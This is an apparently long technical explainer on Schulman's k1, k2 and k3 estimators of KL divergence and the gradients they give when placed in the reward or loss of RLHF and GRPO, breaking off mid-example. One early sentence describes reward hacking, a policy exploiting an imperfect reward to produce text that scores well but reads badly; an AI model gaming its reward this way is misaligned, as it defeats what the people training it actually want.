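# Schulman's k1, k2 and k3 estimators of KL divergence in RLHF and GRPO

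## How the three estimators measure KL divergence

k1, k2 and k3 are formulas that use random samples to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning use them to track how far a model has moved from its starting point and to penalise it for moving too far. Schulman described all three in a short note, *Approximating KL Divergence* (7 March 2020). k3 later became part of the training loss of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

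### The penalty and the quantity behind it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy, written π, is the distribution over responses defined by the model being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses to prompts, a reward function based on people's preferences scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

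The score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A policy that maximises it without restraint can end up producing text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that training started from, as a reference model, π_ref. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as

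average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets the price of each unit of divergence. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give further reasons for the penalty: it steadies training, and in reasoning models it helps to preserve abilities that the base model already had.

The divergence itself is a sum over all possible responses y:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

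With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions changes the value. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages log(π/π_ref) over responses from the policy, and it is large when the policy gives probability to responses that the reference model gives almost none (RLHF Book, *Lecture 10*). The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over responses from the reference model, and it is large when the policy gives very little probability to responses the reference model often writes. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL. Because the names are not used consistently, it is safer to write out the formula. For example, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).

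As an example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193 nats, and the forward KL is 0.223 nats.

This sum is infeasible to compute for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. Responses also have no maximum length in principle, so the sum has infinitely many terms, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, see no reason to expect an efficient shortcut for neural language models. But it is easy to sample a response from the policy and compute its probability under both models. Since the reverse KL is an average over the policy's responses, it can be estimated from a batch of these samples.

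An estimator is a formula that estimates a true value from samples. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate, taken over all possible samples, and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from that average, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Averaging over n independent samples divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a small bias adds little to the error in a small batch but accounts for most of it in a very large one.

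### Building k1, k2 and k3

All three estimators use the ratio r = π_ref(y)/π(y), for a response or a single token y that comes from the policy.

k1 = −log r is the term inside the definition of KL, so it is unbiased by construction. In the two-response example it equals 0.470 for the first response and −0.916 for the second. A divergence cannot be negative, but one sample in five gives a negative estimate here, and the correct mean of 0.193 emerges only because values of opposite sign cancel.

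That cancellation is hardest to achieve when the models are close. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that, for nearby distributions, both directions of KL are approximately half the variance of the log-ratio, and uses this variance to monitor training. The standard deviation of k1 is therefore about √(2·KL), which is √(2/KL) times the true value. This ratio grows without limit as KL shrinks, and is about 20 at a KL of 0.005.

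k2 = ½(log r)² removes the sign. Every sample then shows how far apart the two probabilities are, in whichever direction, and the estimate is never negative. The cost is a bias. In the example k2 is 0.110 or 0.420, with a mean of 0.172, about 11% too low.

Schulman explained why the bias is often small by way of f-divergences, the family of measures that take the form of an average of f(r) for some convex function f. KL corresponds to f(x) = −log x and k2 to f(x) = ½(log x)². If the two distributions differ by a small change θ in their parameters, any such measure with a smooth f equals

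½ f″(1) θᵀFθ + terms of third order

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly the distribution changes as its parameters move. Both functions have f″(1) = 1, so the mean of k2 and the KL agree to second order. (Strictly, ½(log x)² is convex only up to x = e, so k2's mean is not a true f-divergence. The expansion depends only on how f behaves near 1, and it survives.)

k3 = r − 1 − log r keeps k2's positive sign and loses its bias. The method is a control variate: add to k1 something whose average is known to be zero and which tends to be low when k1 is high. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ π(y)·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so r − 1 has mean zero. It follows that −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for every choice of λ. The λ with the least variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman set λ = 1, for a different reason. Because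 log x is never more than x − 1, the result is then never negative. It is the vertical gap between the logarithm curve and its tangent at 1.

With u = log r, k3 is eᵘ − 1 − u = u²/2 + u³/6 + …, where the first term is k2, so k2 and k3 are nearly equal when r is near 1. In the example, k3 is 0.095 or 0.584, and its mean is exactly the KL divergence.

| | First response (probability 0.8) | Second response (probability 0.2) | Mean | Standard deviation |
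|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.196 |

### Is k3 "strictly better"?

Schulman tested the estimators on two pairs of normal distributions with standard deviation 1, using ten million samples for each pair. The means were 0.1 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other. The first two rows below give his results, with bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL. The third row gives directly calculated values for means 2 apart.

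| Distance between means | True KL | Deviation of k1 | Deviation of k2 | Deviation of k3 | Bias of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.45 | 3.5 | 100% |

At a KL of 0.005, k3 needs about 200 samples to bring the standard deviation of its estimate down to a tenth of the true value, while k1 needs 40,000. k3 loses most of this advantage at a KL of 0.5.

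After the second test, Schulman wrote that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator". He was comparing it with k2, since k3 had a lower deviation and no bias. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), practitioners also often choose k3 over k1 because of its lower variance. But k3 is not always better than k1 or k2, even for measuring the value of the KL, and an estimator that measures the value well may not give a good gradient.

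In the two-response example, k2 has a lower mean squared error than k3 until the batch reaches about 55 samples, contrary to the ranking of k3 over k2. This is because k2's standard deviation is 0.124, compared with 0.196 for k3, and its bias is small. Tang and Munos measured how the error depends on batch size in a small tabular problem, averaging over 100 simulations. They found that k2 and k3 both had lower error than k1 when there were few samples, but that k2's error levelled off at its bias as the number of samples grew.

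To compare k3 with k1, start from k3 = k1 + (r − 1). The variance of a sum gives

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) + 2 Cov(k1, r)

Since r has mean 1, its variance is the average of (r − 1)², which is the chi-squared divergence χ²(π_ref‖π). The covariance is the average of −r log r minus the product of the two means, KL(π‖π_ref) · 1. Multiplying by r turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference model, so the average of −r log r is −KL(π_ref‖π). Amini and colleagues prove the same result for the covariance: it is minus the sum of the two KLs, and therefore never positive. Putting the pieces together,

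Var(k3) = Var(k1) + χ²(π_ref‖π) − 2[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

In the two-response example this is 0.307 + 0.563 − 0.832 = 0.038, the square of the 0.196 in the table.

k3 is the less noisy estimator exactly when χ² is smaller than twice the sum of the two KLs. For close distributions Var(k1) and χ² are each about 2·KL, while the subtracted term is about 4·KL, so the leading terms cancel and very little noise remains. As the distributions separate, the balance shifts. The chi-squared divergence averages the square of r, while the KLs involve only its logarithm, so a few responses that the reference model likes and the policy has nearly dropped can make χ² enormous.

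For normal distributions with equal widths and means d apart, both KLs are d²/2, Var(k1) is d², and χ² is exp(d²) − 1. The formula becomes Var(k3) = exp(d²) − 1 − d², which reproduces Schulman's 1.42 and 1.7. Var(k3) exceeds Var(k1) when d² is above 1.256, or KL above about 0.63. Schulman's second test has a KL of 0.5, just below that threshold. With means 2 apart, k3 needs about twelve times as many samples as k1 for the same precision.

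The figure of 0.63 applies to normal distributions of equal width. When the widths differ, problems can appear much sooner, and Liu and colleagues show that k3's variance can be infinite. For two normal distributions, it is finite only if the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. They drew 10,000 samples from a policy with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, using a standard normal distribution as the reference. The true KL is 1.134. In four runs, the mean of k1 stayed between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 gave 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98, with a sample standard deviation that ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. k3 is still unbiased here, but its correct average depends on samples so rare that 10,000 draws mostly miss them, and without them the estimate is too low. A policy that has become much more certain than its reference model resembles the narrow distribution in this example.

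The same appendix gives a case in which k3 is biased. The policy is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform on 0 to 2, so every sample has r = 0.5. k1 is then always log 2 = 0.693, which is the exact KL, while k3 is always 0.193. The proof that r averages to 1 assumed that the policy can produce everything the reference can, but here half of the reference's probability lies outside the policy's range.

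Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so an exact gap of this kind is unusual. A similar problem can arise when the sampler and the estimator use different distributions, for instance if the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens and the estimator uses the full distribution. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of a ready-made k3 function, warns that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user passes in. On other tokens the result is still non-negative, so it looks plausible, but it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

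Experiments on language models show how much the tail can increase k3's spread. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews and compared it with the original model on 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. Their k1 estimate averaged 6.76 nats and k3 averaged 6.28, with a much larger spread. Negative reviews caused the problem because they had been common before fine-tuning and had become rare. They attribute k3's shortfall to numerical instability, though missing the rarest of these reviews would also lower the estimate. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the experiment with their own fine-tuned model and found a single-sample standard deviation of 3.32 for k1 and 35.67 for k3.

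These estimates are for whole responses, where the KL is far beyond the crossing point, but GRPO applies k3 to one token at a time. Responses in the repeated experiment had at most 50 tokens, so 6.7 nats per response is roughly 0.13 per token, where k3 should usually do well. However, a low average doesn't rule out individual tokens with very large ratios, and those tokens determine k3's variance.

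### Averaging over the next token

k3 adds a correction to the log-ratio of the token that happened to come up. Amini and colleagues instead make use of all the tokens that could have come up. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs between the two models' next-token distributions, one for each position. Summing over every possible response is hopeless, but summing over a vocabulary is not, and the policy has already computed the probabilities it needs in order to pick a token. So at each position of a sampled response their estimator replaces log(π/π_ref) for the chosen token with the exact next-token KL:

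Σ over tokens v of π(v | text so far) · log[π(v | text so far)/π_ref(v | text so far)]

It then adds up the KL terms across positions. This method is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its conditional average. The result is unbiased, and it cannot be negative because every term is a KL. In the two-response example, it gives 0.193 every time if each response is a single token. With longer responses, it varies only with the text the policy has written before each position.

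Computing the exact sum over the vocabulary adds only modest arithmetic. Amini and colleagues calculate that it does not change the order of the running time, since producing the next-token probabilities already takes more work per vocabulary entry. Memory is the harder constraint. Zhang and Ba point out that the exact sum needs storage proportional to the vocabulary size at every position, while k1, k2 and k3 need only the probabilities of the sampled token.

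In the repeated GPT-2 experiment, the standard deviation fell from 3.32 for k1 to 2.05, with the same mean. Re and colleagues also tested larger models and found that variance fell most where the policy and reference were close. Between successive training rounds of a Gemma-2 model, the variance was 6% to 11% of k1's, while for the Tülu-3 model it was still 77%.

Amini and colleagues' theorem that their estimator never has more variance than k1 is wrong as stated. Re and colleagues give a counterexample with two-token responses. The policy writes "ax" or "bx" with probability ½ each. The reference model writes "ax" and "bx" with probability ¼ each, and "bz" with probability ½. k1 equals log 2 for both of the policy's responses, so it has no variance. Amini and colleagues' estimator, which uses exact sums over the next token, gives 0.144 for "ax" and 1.242 for "bx". These values average to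 the correct KL divergence, log 2, but they vary. In k1, the low log-ratio of "b" offsets the high log-ratio of the "x" that follows it, and averaging over the first token removes this offset. The usual guarantee that averaging doesn't increase variance applies when the whole estimate is averaged under one condition, but this estimator averages each position's term conditional on the tokens before it.

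Such cases are uncommon in practice. Re and colleagues found that the alternative had lower variance than k1 on 98.5% of 4,096 prompts, although k1 had the lower variance on 12.3% of the Tülu-3 prompts. They address this by mixing the two estimators with a weight fitted to the data. On the prompts where fully replacing k1 had raised the variance, the median variance was 13% above k1's with full replacement and 3% below it with the fitted mixture.

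## What gradient each estimator gives in the reward and in the loss

A good estimate of the KL divergence shows how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. A penalty also has to pull the policy back, which depends only on its gradient, the set of derivatives that the optimiser uses to adjust the parameters. The same estimator can give the right gradient, a different one or none at all, depending on whether the training code puts it in the reward or in the loss.

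### Where PPO and GRPO apply the penalty

OpenAI trained its instruction-following model InstructGPT in 2022 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and put the penalty in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the reward for each token in this scheme as

reward-model score − β log(π/π_ref)

The log-ratio is k1, and it enters the reward as a plain number, with no gradient flowing through it. PPO computes a token's advantage by subtracting the prediction of a second network, the value model, from the rewards that follow the token. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

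GRPO drops the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. Instead it samples a group of responses to each question. The advantage A of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and in the simplest version every token in the response gets the same A. The KL penalty moves to the loss. For each token, GRPO maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A] − β(r − 1 − log r)

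averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group. Here ρ = π/π_old compares the current policy with the one that generated the token, and the clip, which keeps ρ within ε of 1, limits how far one batch can move the policy. The last bracket is k3.

*DeepSeekMath* puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward to avoid complicating the advantage, and uses k3 because it is an unbiased estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) that is "guaranteed to be positive" (it is zero when r = 1). But these are properties of k3's value, and the optimiser only uses its gradient.

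The experiments used β = 0.04, 64 responses per question and a single update per batch. The samples therefore come from the same policy that the update changes, as the derivations below assume. Samples from an older policy need a correction.

### The two parts of the gradient

The score function, s(y) = ∇log π(y), is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Its expected value under the policy is zero. Because ∇π = π·s, that expected value is Σ π(y)s(y) = Σ ∇π(y). This is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

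Now take any quantity f(y) that depends on the parameters, such as k1, and average it over the policy's samples. By the product rule,

∇ Σ π(y)f(y) = Σ π(y)∇f(y) + Σ π(y)f(y)s(y)

The first sum, the formula part, is the change in f for responses already sampled. The second, the sampling part, arises because changing the parameters also changes how often each response is sampled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state this decomposition as a general theorem in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, and Tang and Munos use it to explain what goes wrong with KL penalties.

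Putting the estimate f in the loss gives only the formula part of the gradient, because the software differentiates the average of f over a batch and treats the batch as fixed data. In the reward, f is a plain number that multiplies the score function, like any other reward, so only the sampling part remains. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that putting the same estimate in both places recovers the full gradient, up to a normalising factor.

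### Deriving each case

The gradients of the two KL divergences come first, as a standard for comparison. For the reverse KL, f is log π − log π_ref. The reference model is frozen, so ∇f = s, and the formula part averages to zero. Only the sampling part remains:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = average of (−log r)·s

The forward KL is an average over the reference model's samples, which do not depend on the parameters being trained. Its gradient is therefore the average of −s over those samples. Multiplying by r turns this into an average over the policy's samples, and adding s, which averages to zero, gives

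∇KL(π_ref‖π) = average of (1 − r)·s

**k1 in the reward** multiplies the score function by −log r, so it gives the reverse-KL gradient.

**k1 in the loss** has the gradient s, which averages to zero. This gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, so the term adds noise to the update without pulling the policy towards the reference.

**k2 in the loss** also gives the reverse-KL gradient. Differentiating ½(log r)² gives −log r times s, the same as k1 in the reward for every sample. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, so its full gradient would also be wrong, but putting it in the loss drops the part of the gradient that comes from sampling, and the remaining part is exactly right. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence with k1 in the reward and describe their proof, from October 2025, as the first. Tang and Munos had already shown in June that differentiating k2 gives an unbiased gradient.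 They also noted that developers often get the same gradient by multiplying log π by a log-ratio that they hold constant, which is equivalent to putting k1 in the reward.

**k3 in the loss** gives the forward-KL gradient. The derivative of r is −r·s and the derivative of −log r is s, so their sum is (1 − r)·s. In GRPO, the forward KL is between the two models' next-token distributions at each token.

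**k3 in the reward** gives a gradient equal to the average of k3·s. Since k3 = −log r − (1 − r), this average is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

**k2 in the reward** gives the gradient of k2's own average minus the reverse-KL gradient. Those two nearly cancel when the models are close.

We can check all six with the two-response example from the previous section, where the policy is (0.8, 0.2) and the reference is (0.5, 0.5). A logit is the raw score a model gives an outcome before converting scores to probabilities. If the first response's logit rises slightly, the first response's log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the second's at −0.8, and these rates are the values of s.

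| Estimator and placement | Multiplier of s | Gradient from first response | Gradient from second response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log r | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −log r | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |
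| k2 in the reward | ½(log r)² | 0.022 | −0.336 | −0.049 |

The true reverse-KL gradient is 0.222. The optimiser moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive value lowers the first logit and brings the policy back from 0.8 towards 0.5. The two negative values push the policy further from 0.5. Adding the two rows for k3 gives the true gradient, 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222, because together they include both parts of the gradient.

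A penalty in the reward makes responses with above-average penalties rarer and those with below-average penalties more common, so it can push the policy away from the reference even if it is never negative. k1 lowers the reward of the first response, which the policy overproduces, by 0.470β and raises the reward of the second, which is too rare, by 0.916β. k3 lowers both rewards, by 0.095β and 0.584β, and the larger penalty makes the second response rarer still. k1's negative values make it a noisy measurement, but a penalty in the reward needs them to raise the reward of responses that are too rare.

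k3 in the reward doesn't always push the wrong way. If the two distributions change places, so that the policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the reference (0.8, 0.2), it pulls towards the reference with 13% of the correct strength. The push away from the reference arises here because the policy is more concentrated than the reference, which is also the usual effect of training on a reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that language models trained with k3 in the reward collapsed.

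### How hard each penalty pulls

The gradients of k3 in the loss and of the correct reverse-KL penalty are each the same score function times a multiplier, so on any given token they differ only in that multiplier.

| r = π_ref/π | −log r (reverse KL) | 1 − r (k3 in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.6 | −99 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

A positive multiplier makes the token less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. Liu and colleagues describe 1 − r as a first-order approximation to −log r, accurate only near r = 1. The approximation is never above −log r, so k3 in the loss pushes down too weakly on tokens that the policy overproduces and pushes up too strongly on tokens it has nearly dropped.

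However much the policy overproduces a token, 1 − r stays below 1, so the penalty's multiplier stays below β. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes a typical advantage about 1, so with β = 0.04 the penalty can offset only a small fraction of it. The reverse-KL multiplier keeps growing as r falls, although slowly, and at r = 0.01 it is 0.18 after multiplying by β.

Liu and colleagues warn of explosive updates when r is large. Single samples can produce them, but the average pull is bounded because tokens with a very large r are rarely sampled. Each token contributes its probability times its multiplier to the average, which is π(1 − r) = π − π_ref. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy has cut it to 0.001. The multiplier is then −99, but it appears about once in a thousand samples, so it contributes −0.099 to the average, compared with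 −0.005 under the reverse KL. The average pull is about 21 times stronger, but most batches don't contain the token, and an occasional batch gets a very large pull from it. Liu and colleagues point out that the variance of this multiplier is the chi-squared divergence, which can also make k3 a noisy estimate of the KL.

### The two penalties have different optima

Without a reward, minimizing either direction of KL gives the reference policy, since both are zero only when the policy equals the reference. When a reward favors a different policy, the two penalties lead to different optimal policies, and Tang and Munos give a formula for each.

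At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same constant for every response. Writing R(y) for the reward, the reverse-KL penalty gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

and the forward-KL penalty gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(c − R(y))

where the constant c is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

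If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1, the reverse KL makes the better answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the worse one. The worse answer then has a probability of about 0.005%. Under the forward KL, c is 1.0525 and the worse answer has a probability of 0.05/1.0525, or 4.8%, which is about a thousand times as high.

The two penalties also respond differently to β. Halving it to 0.05 roughly halves the worse answer's share under the forward KL, to 2.4%, but cuts the share under the reverse KL by another factor of 22,000. A β tuned for one penalty is therefore little help in choosing β for the other. Which optimum is better depends on the reward. If the reward is reliable, the 4.8% is wasted on a bad answer, but if it is flawed, the forward KL keeps some probability on answers that the reward undervalues.

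Tang and Munos tested whether training reaches these different policies on a bandit, a problem with a single choice among a fixed set of options, or arms. With 100 arms, they could calculate the true gradient and both optimal policies exactly. They initialized the policy and the reference randomly, used four samples per update by default and repeated every experiment 100 times.

In the first measurements, the error in the reverse-KL gradient that k2 produces in the loss kept falling as the number of samples grew. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the error levelled off, so the remaining error came from bias, which more samples would not remove.

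The next experiment used no reward and trained the policy only to approach the reference. The correct gradient reduced the KL as expected. k3 in the loss also reduced it, but more slowly. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose, probably because its updates, which average to zero, let the parameters drift at random.

The last test added random rewards and started the policy at the reference. With the correct gradient, the policy approached the reverse-KL optimum, and it got closer with more samples per update. With k1 or k3 in the loss, it got no closer to that optimum than it was at the start. With k3 in the loss, its distance to the forward-KL optimum did shrink as the number of samples increased, so it was converging to the optimum of a different objective. This confirms the derivation in a setting where the right answer is known, but it doesn't show that the forward-KL optimum is worse for a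 language model.

### A bug or a choice of divergence?

*DeepSeekMath* writes its penalty as KL(π‖π_ref), but the gradient of its loss is that of KL(π_ref‖π). In June 2025, Tang and Munos called such implementations "a bug rather than a design". Their best argument concerns the control variate λ(r − 1), which turns k1 into k3 when λ = 1. In the loss, this term's average gradient is λ times the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), and k1's is zero. In the two-response example, λ = 0.5 would reduce the average gradient from 0.300 to 0.150, and λ = 0 would reduce it to zero, although the KL estimate would be unbiased in each case. The whole pull towards the reference therefore comes from a term meant to reduce noise, and its strength depends on λ, which Schulman set to 1 only to keep the estimate from going negative.

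Zhang and colleagues (May 2025) treat the direction of the KL as one of several design choices. They derive separate losses for the forward and reverse KL, each with a gradient that matches its stated objective. In their training runs, neither direction performed best on every benchmark. Tang and Munos credit them with independently noticing that k3 enforces the other direction. Tang and Munos call this a mistake; Zhang and colleagues do not, though they criticize GRPO's penalty for lacking a correction for samples from an older policy.

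They also show that k3's average is the "unnormalised" KL, which adds Σ(π_ref − π) to the usual sum. The added term is zero for probability distributions, so k3 is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. But k3 in the loss is still not a reverse-KL penalty, because the loss omits the part of the gradient that comes from sampling.

The two readings are compatible. A forward-KL penalty is a legitimate choice with a well-defined optimum, and a developer might use it to keep some probability on every answer that is likely under the reference model. But "bug" better describes how GRPO came to have one. The appendix to *DeepSeekMath* derives the multiplier, A + β(r − 1), without identifying it as the forward KL's, and the paper justifies k3 by its accuracy as an estimate of the reverse KL.

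## Correcting for old samples and whole sequences

The derivations so far assume that the current policy produced the samples and that each response is a single choice. In practice, an earlier version of the policy usually generated the responses, and each response is a sequence of hundreds or thousands of choices. Both differences change the gradient of a KL penalty, and each needs a separate correction.

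### Where old samples come from

Generating text is slow, so developers reuse it. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report (DeepSeek, 2025) describes the usual practice, which is to generate a large batch of responses, split it into mini-batches and make one update with each. After the first update, the policy π differs from the old policy π_old that generated the remaining responses. Asynchronous training, which *A Comedy of Estimators* describes as common in large runs, increases this difference because generation continues while the policy changes. A response can come from a policy several versions old by the time it is used for training.

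A mismatch can exist even before the first update. The software that generates text is optimised for speed, and its probabilities can differ from those the training software computes with the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the two programs may route the same token through different ones. DeepSeek therefore records the routing used during generation and repeats it in training.

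GRPO corrects for old samples in its reward term by multiplying it by ρ = π/π_old. Its k3 term has no such weight, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in May 2025. Liu and colleagues later called the same omission a common pitfall when developers put any of the estimators in the loss. A penalty in the reward gets the weight automatically, because PPO multiplies the whole advantage by ρ.

In the two-response example, the policy is (0.8, 0.2) and the reference is (0.5, 0.5). If the samples come from an old policy of (0.7, 0.3), the average gradient of k3 in the loss rises from 0.300 to 0.413, which doesn't match the gradient of KL in either direction. k1 in the loss had an average gradient of zero on fresh samples, but now its average is −0.100. Minimizing k1 lowers the log-probability of the old policy's samples, which pushes the current policy away from the old one.

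### Weighting the KL term

Multiplying by ρ turns an average over the old policy's samples into one over the current policy's, since π_old · ρ = π. The average of ρ·k3 over old samples is therefore the exact KL. Because π_old doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, differentiating ρ·k3 at each sample and then averaging gives the full gradient. Differentiating ρ adds the part that comes from sampling, which is missing when k3 is used in the loss without ρ.

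The derivative of ρ is ρ·s, where s is the score function ∇log π, and the derivative of k3 is (1 − r)·s. By the product rule,

∇(ρ·k3) = ρ·k3·s + ρ·(1 − r)·s = ρ·(k3 + 1 − r)·s = ρ·k1·s

The last step uses k3 = k1 + r − 1. The result holds for every sample, not only on average. Putting k1 in the reward also contributes ρ·k1·s to a weighted policy gradient, so for a single token, corrected k3 in the loss is the same penalty as k1 in the reward. The low variance that makes k3 useful for measuring KL does not help here, because the update contains only k1.

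Writing out the product shows why:

ρ·k3 = ρ·k1 + π_ref/π_old − ρ

The middle term contains no trainable parameters, so its gradient is zero and it can't affect the update, though it can steady the logged value of the penalty. The gradient of ρ·k1 alone is ρ·(k1 + 1)·s. The last term subtracts ρ, which leaves a gradient of ρ·k1·s. The part it removes, ρ·s, averages to zero over old samples.

That extra term only adds noise when the policy is close to the reference. If the two are equal, ρ·k3 has a zero gradient on every sample, while ρ·k1 still has a gradient of ρ·s. When they are further apart, the extra term can partly cancel the variation in k1. In the two-response example with fresh samples, the gradient's standard deviation is 0.144 for ρ·k1 and 0.256 for ρ·k3.

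All of this requires the gradient to flow through ρ. If the code detaches ρ, treating it as a constant, only ρ·(1 − r)·s is left and the forward-KL gradient returns. This mistake is easiest to make with fresh samples, where ρ equals 1 and seems safe to leave out. Zhang and Ba avoid it by writing the ratio as π/sg(π), where sg(π) is π held constant. This ratio always equals 1, but its gradient is s.

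For k2, by contrast, ρ has to be detached, because the derivative of k2 is already k1·s and a gradient through ρ would add an unwanted ρ·k2·s.

| Term in the loss | Gradient for one sample | Average over old samples in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k3 | (1 − r)·s | 0.413 |
| k2 | k1·s | 0.286 |
| ρ·k3, ρ detached | ρ·(1 − r)·s | 0.300 |
| ρ·k3 | ρ·k1·s | 0.222 |
| ρ·k1 | ρ·(k1 + 1)·s | 0.222 |
| ρ·k2, ρ detached | ρ·k1·s | 0.222 |
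| ρ·k2 | ρ·(k1 + k2)·s | 0.172 |

The true reverse-KL gradient is 0.222.

The match with k1 in the reward is exact only if that k1 uses the current policy's probabilities. Training code may instead compute k1 once per batch using the old policy's probabilities. The average gradient is then missing the gradient of KL(π‖π_old), which is zero at the first update and grows as the policy moves away from π_old. In the example, the average gradient is then 0.136 instead of 0.222.

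### DeepSeek-V3.2 and k3+

DeepSeek adopted ρ·k3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, calling it the "Unbiased KL Estimate". Its main argument is that plain k3 gives "disproportionately large, unbounded weights" to tokens that have become far less likely under the policy than under the reference model. DeepSeek says the resulting noisy updates accumulate, degrade the samples and destabilise training.

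Old samples make this problem worse. The token in the earlier example, with probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy, contributes only −0.099 on average with fresh samples. If the old policy gave it a probability of 0.01, it appears ten times as often and contributes −0.99. Further updates that lower its probability increase the size of the contribution without limit, because the token's frequency in the batch is fixed. With the correction, the multiplier is ρ·k1 = 0.1 × (−4.6) = −0.46, and the average contribution is −0.0046 whatever the old policy was. As the policy's probability for a sampled token approaches zero, ρ·k1 also approaches zero.

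In the opposite case, where a token has become much more likely since the old policy sampled it, ρ can be large. DeepSeek clips ρ in the reward term but not in the KL term. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the reward and the KL penalty in one advantage and clip the weight on both, which reduces the noise from large ratios but introduces some bias.

Importance weighting also assumes that the two policies can produce the same tokens. DeepSeek excludes unlikely tokens when sampling, so it stores the list of excluded tokens and applies it to the current policy as well. It uses several such measures together, so the stability of its training can't be credited to the KL correction alone. DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength varies by domain. In mathematics, for example, a weak penalty or none can work better.

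An alternative called k3+ comes from verl, an open-source training library. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, write it as

k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

The two k2 terms cancel in value, so the logged number is k3. Only the first term has a gradient, so the update uses the gradient of k2, which is k1·s. On fresh samples both the value and the gradient are unbiased, without any ratio in the code.

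On old samples, the value and gradient of k3+ are both biased because it has no importance weight. Its average gradient in the example is 0.286, the same as for plain k2. Multiplying k3+ by a detached ρ corrects both. If ρ is not detached, the average gradient is 0.144, because the gradient of ρ adds back the term that k3 produces in the reward.

### How early tokens change later divergence

A token-level loss takes the gradient of each next-token KL in a response separately and treats the preceding text as fixed. But the policy also generated that text, and its early tokens affect later contexts and therefore the KL at those positions.

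Suppose responses have two tokens, and the first is A or B with probability ½ each under both the policy and the reference. After A, the two models have the same probabilities for the second token. After B, the policy's probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and the reference's are (0.5, 0.5), so the KL for that token is 0.193. The KL of the whole response is half of that, 0.096.

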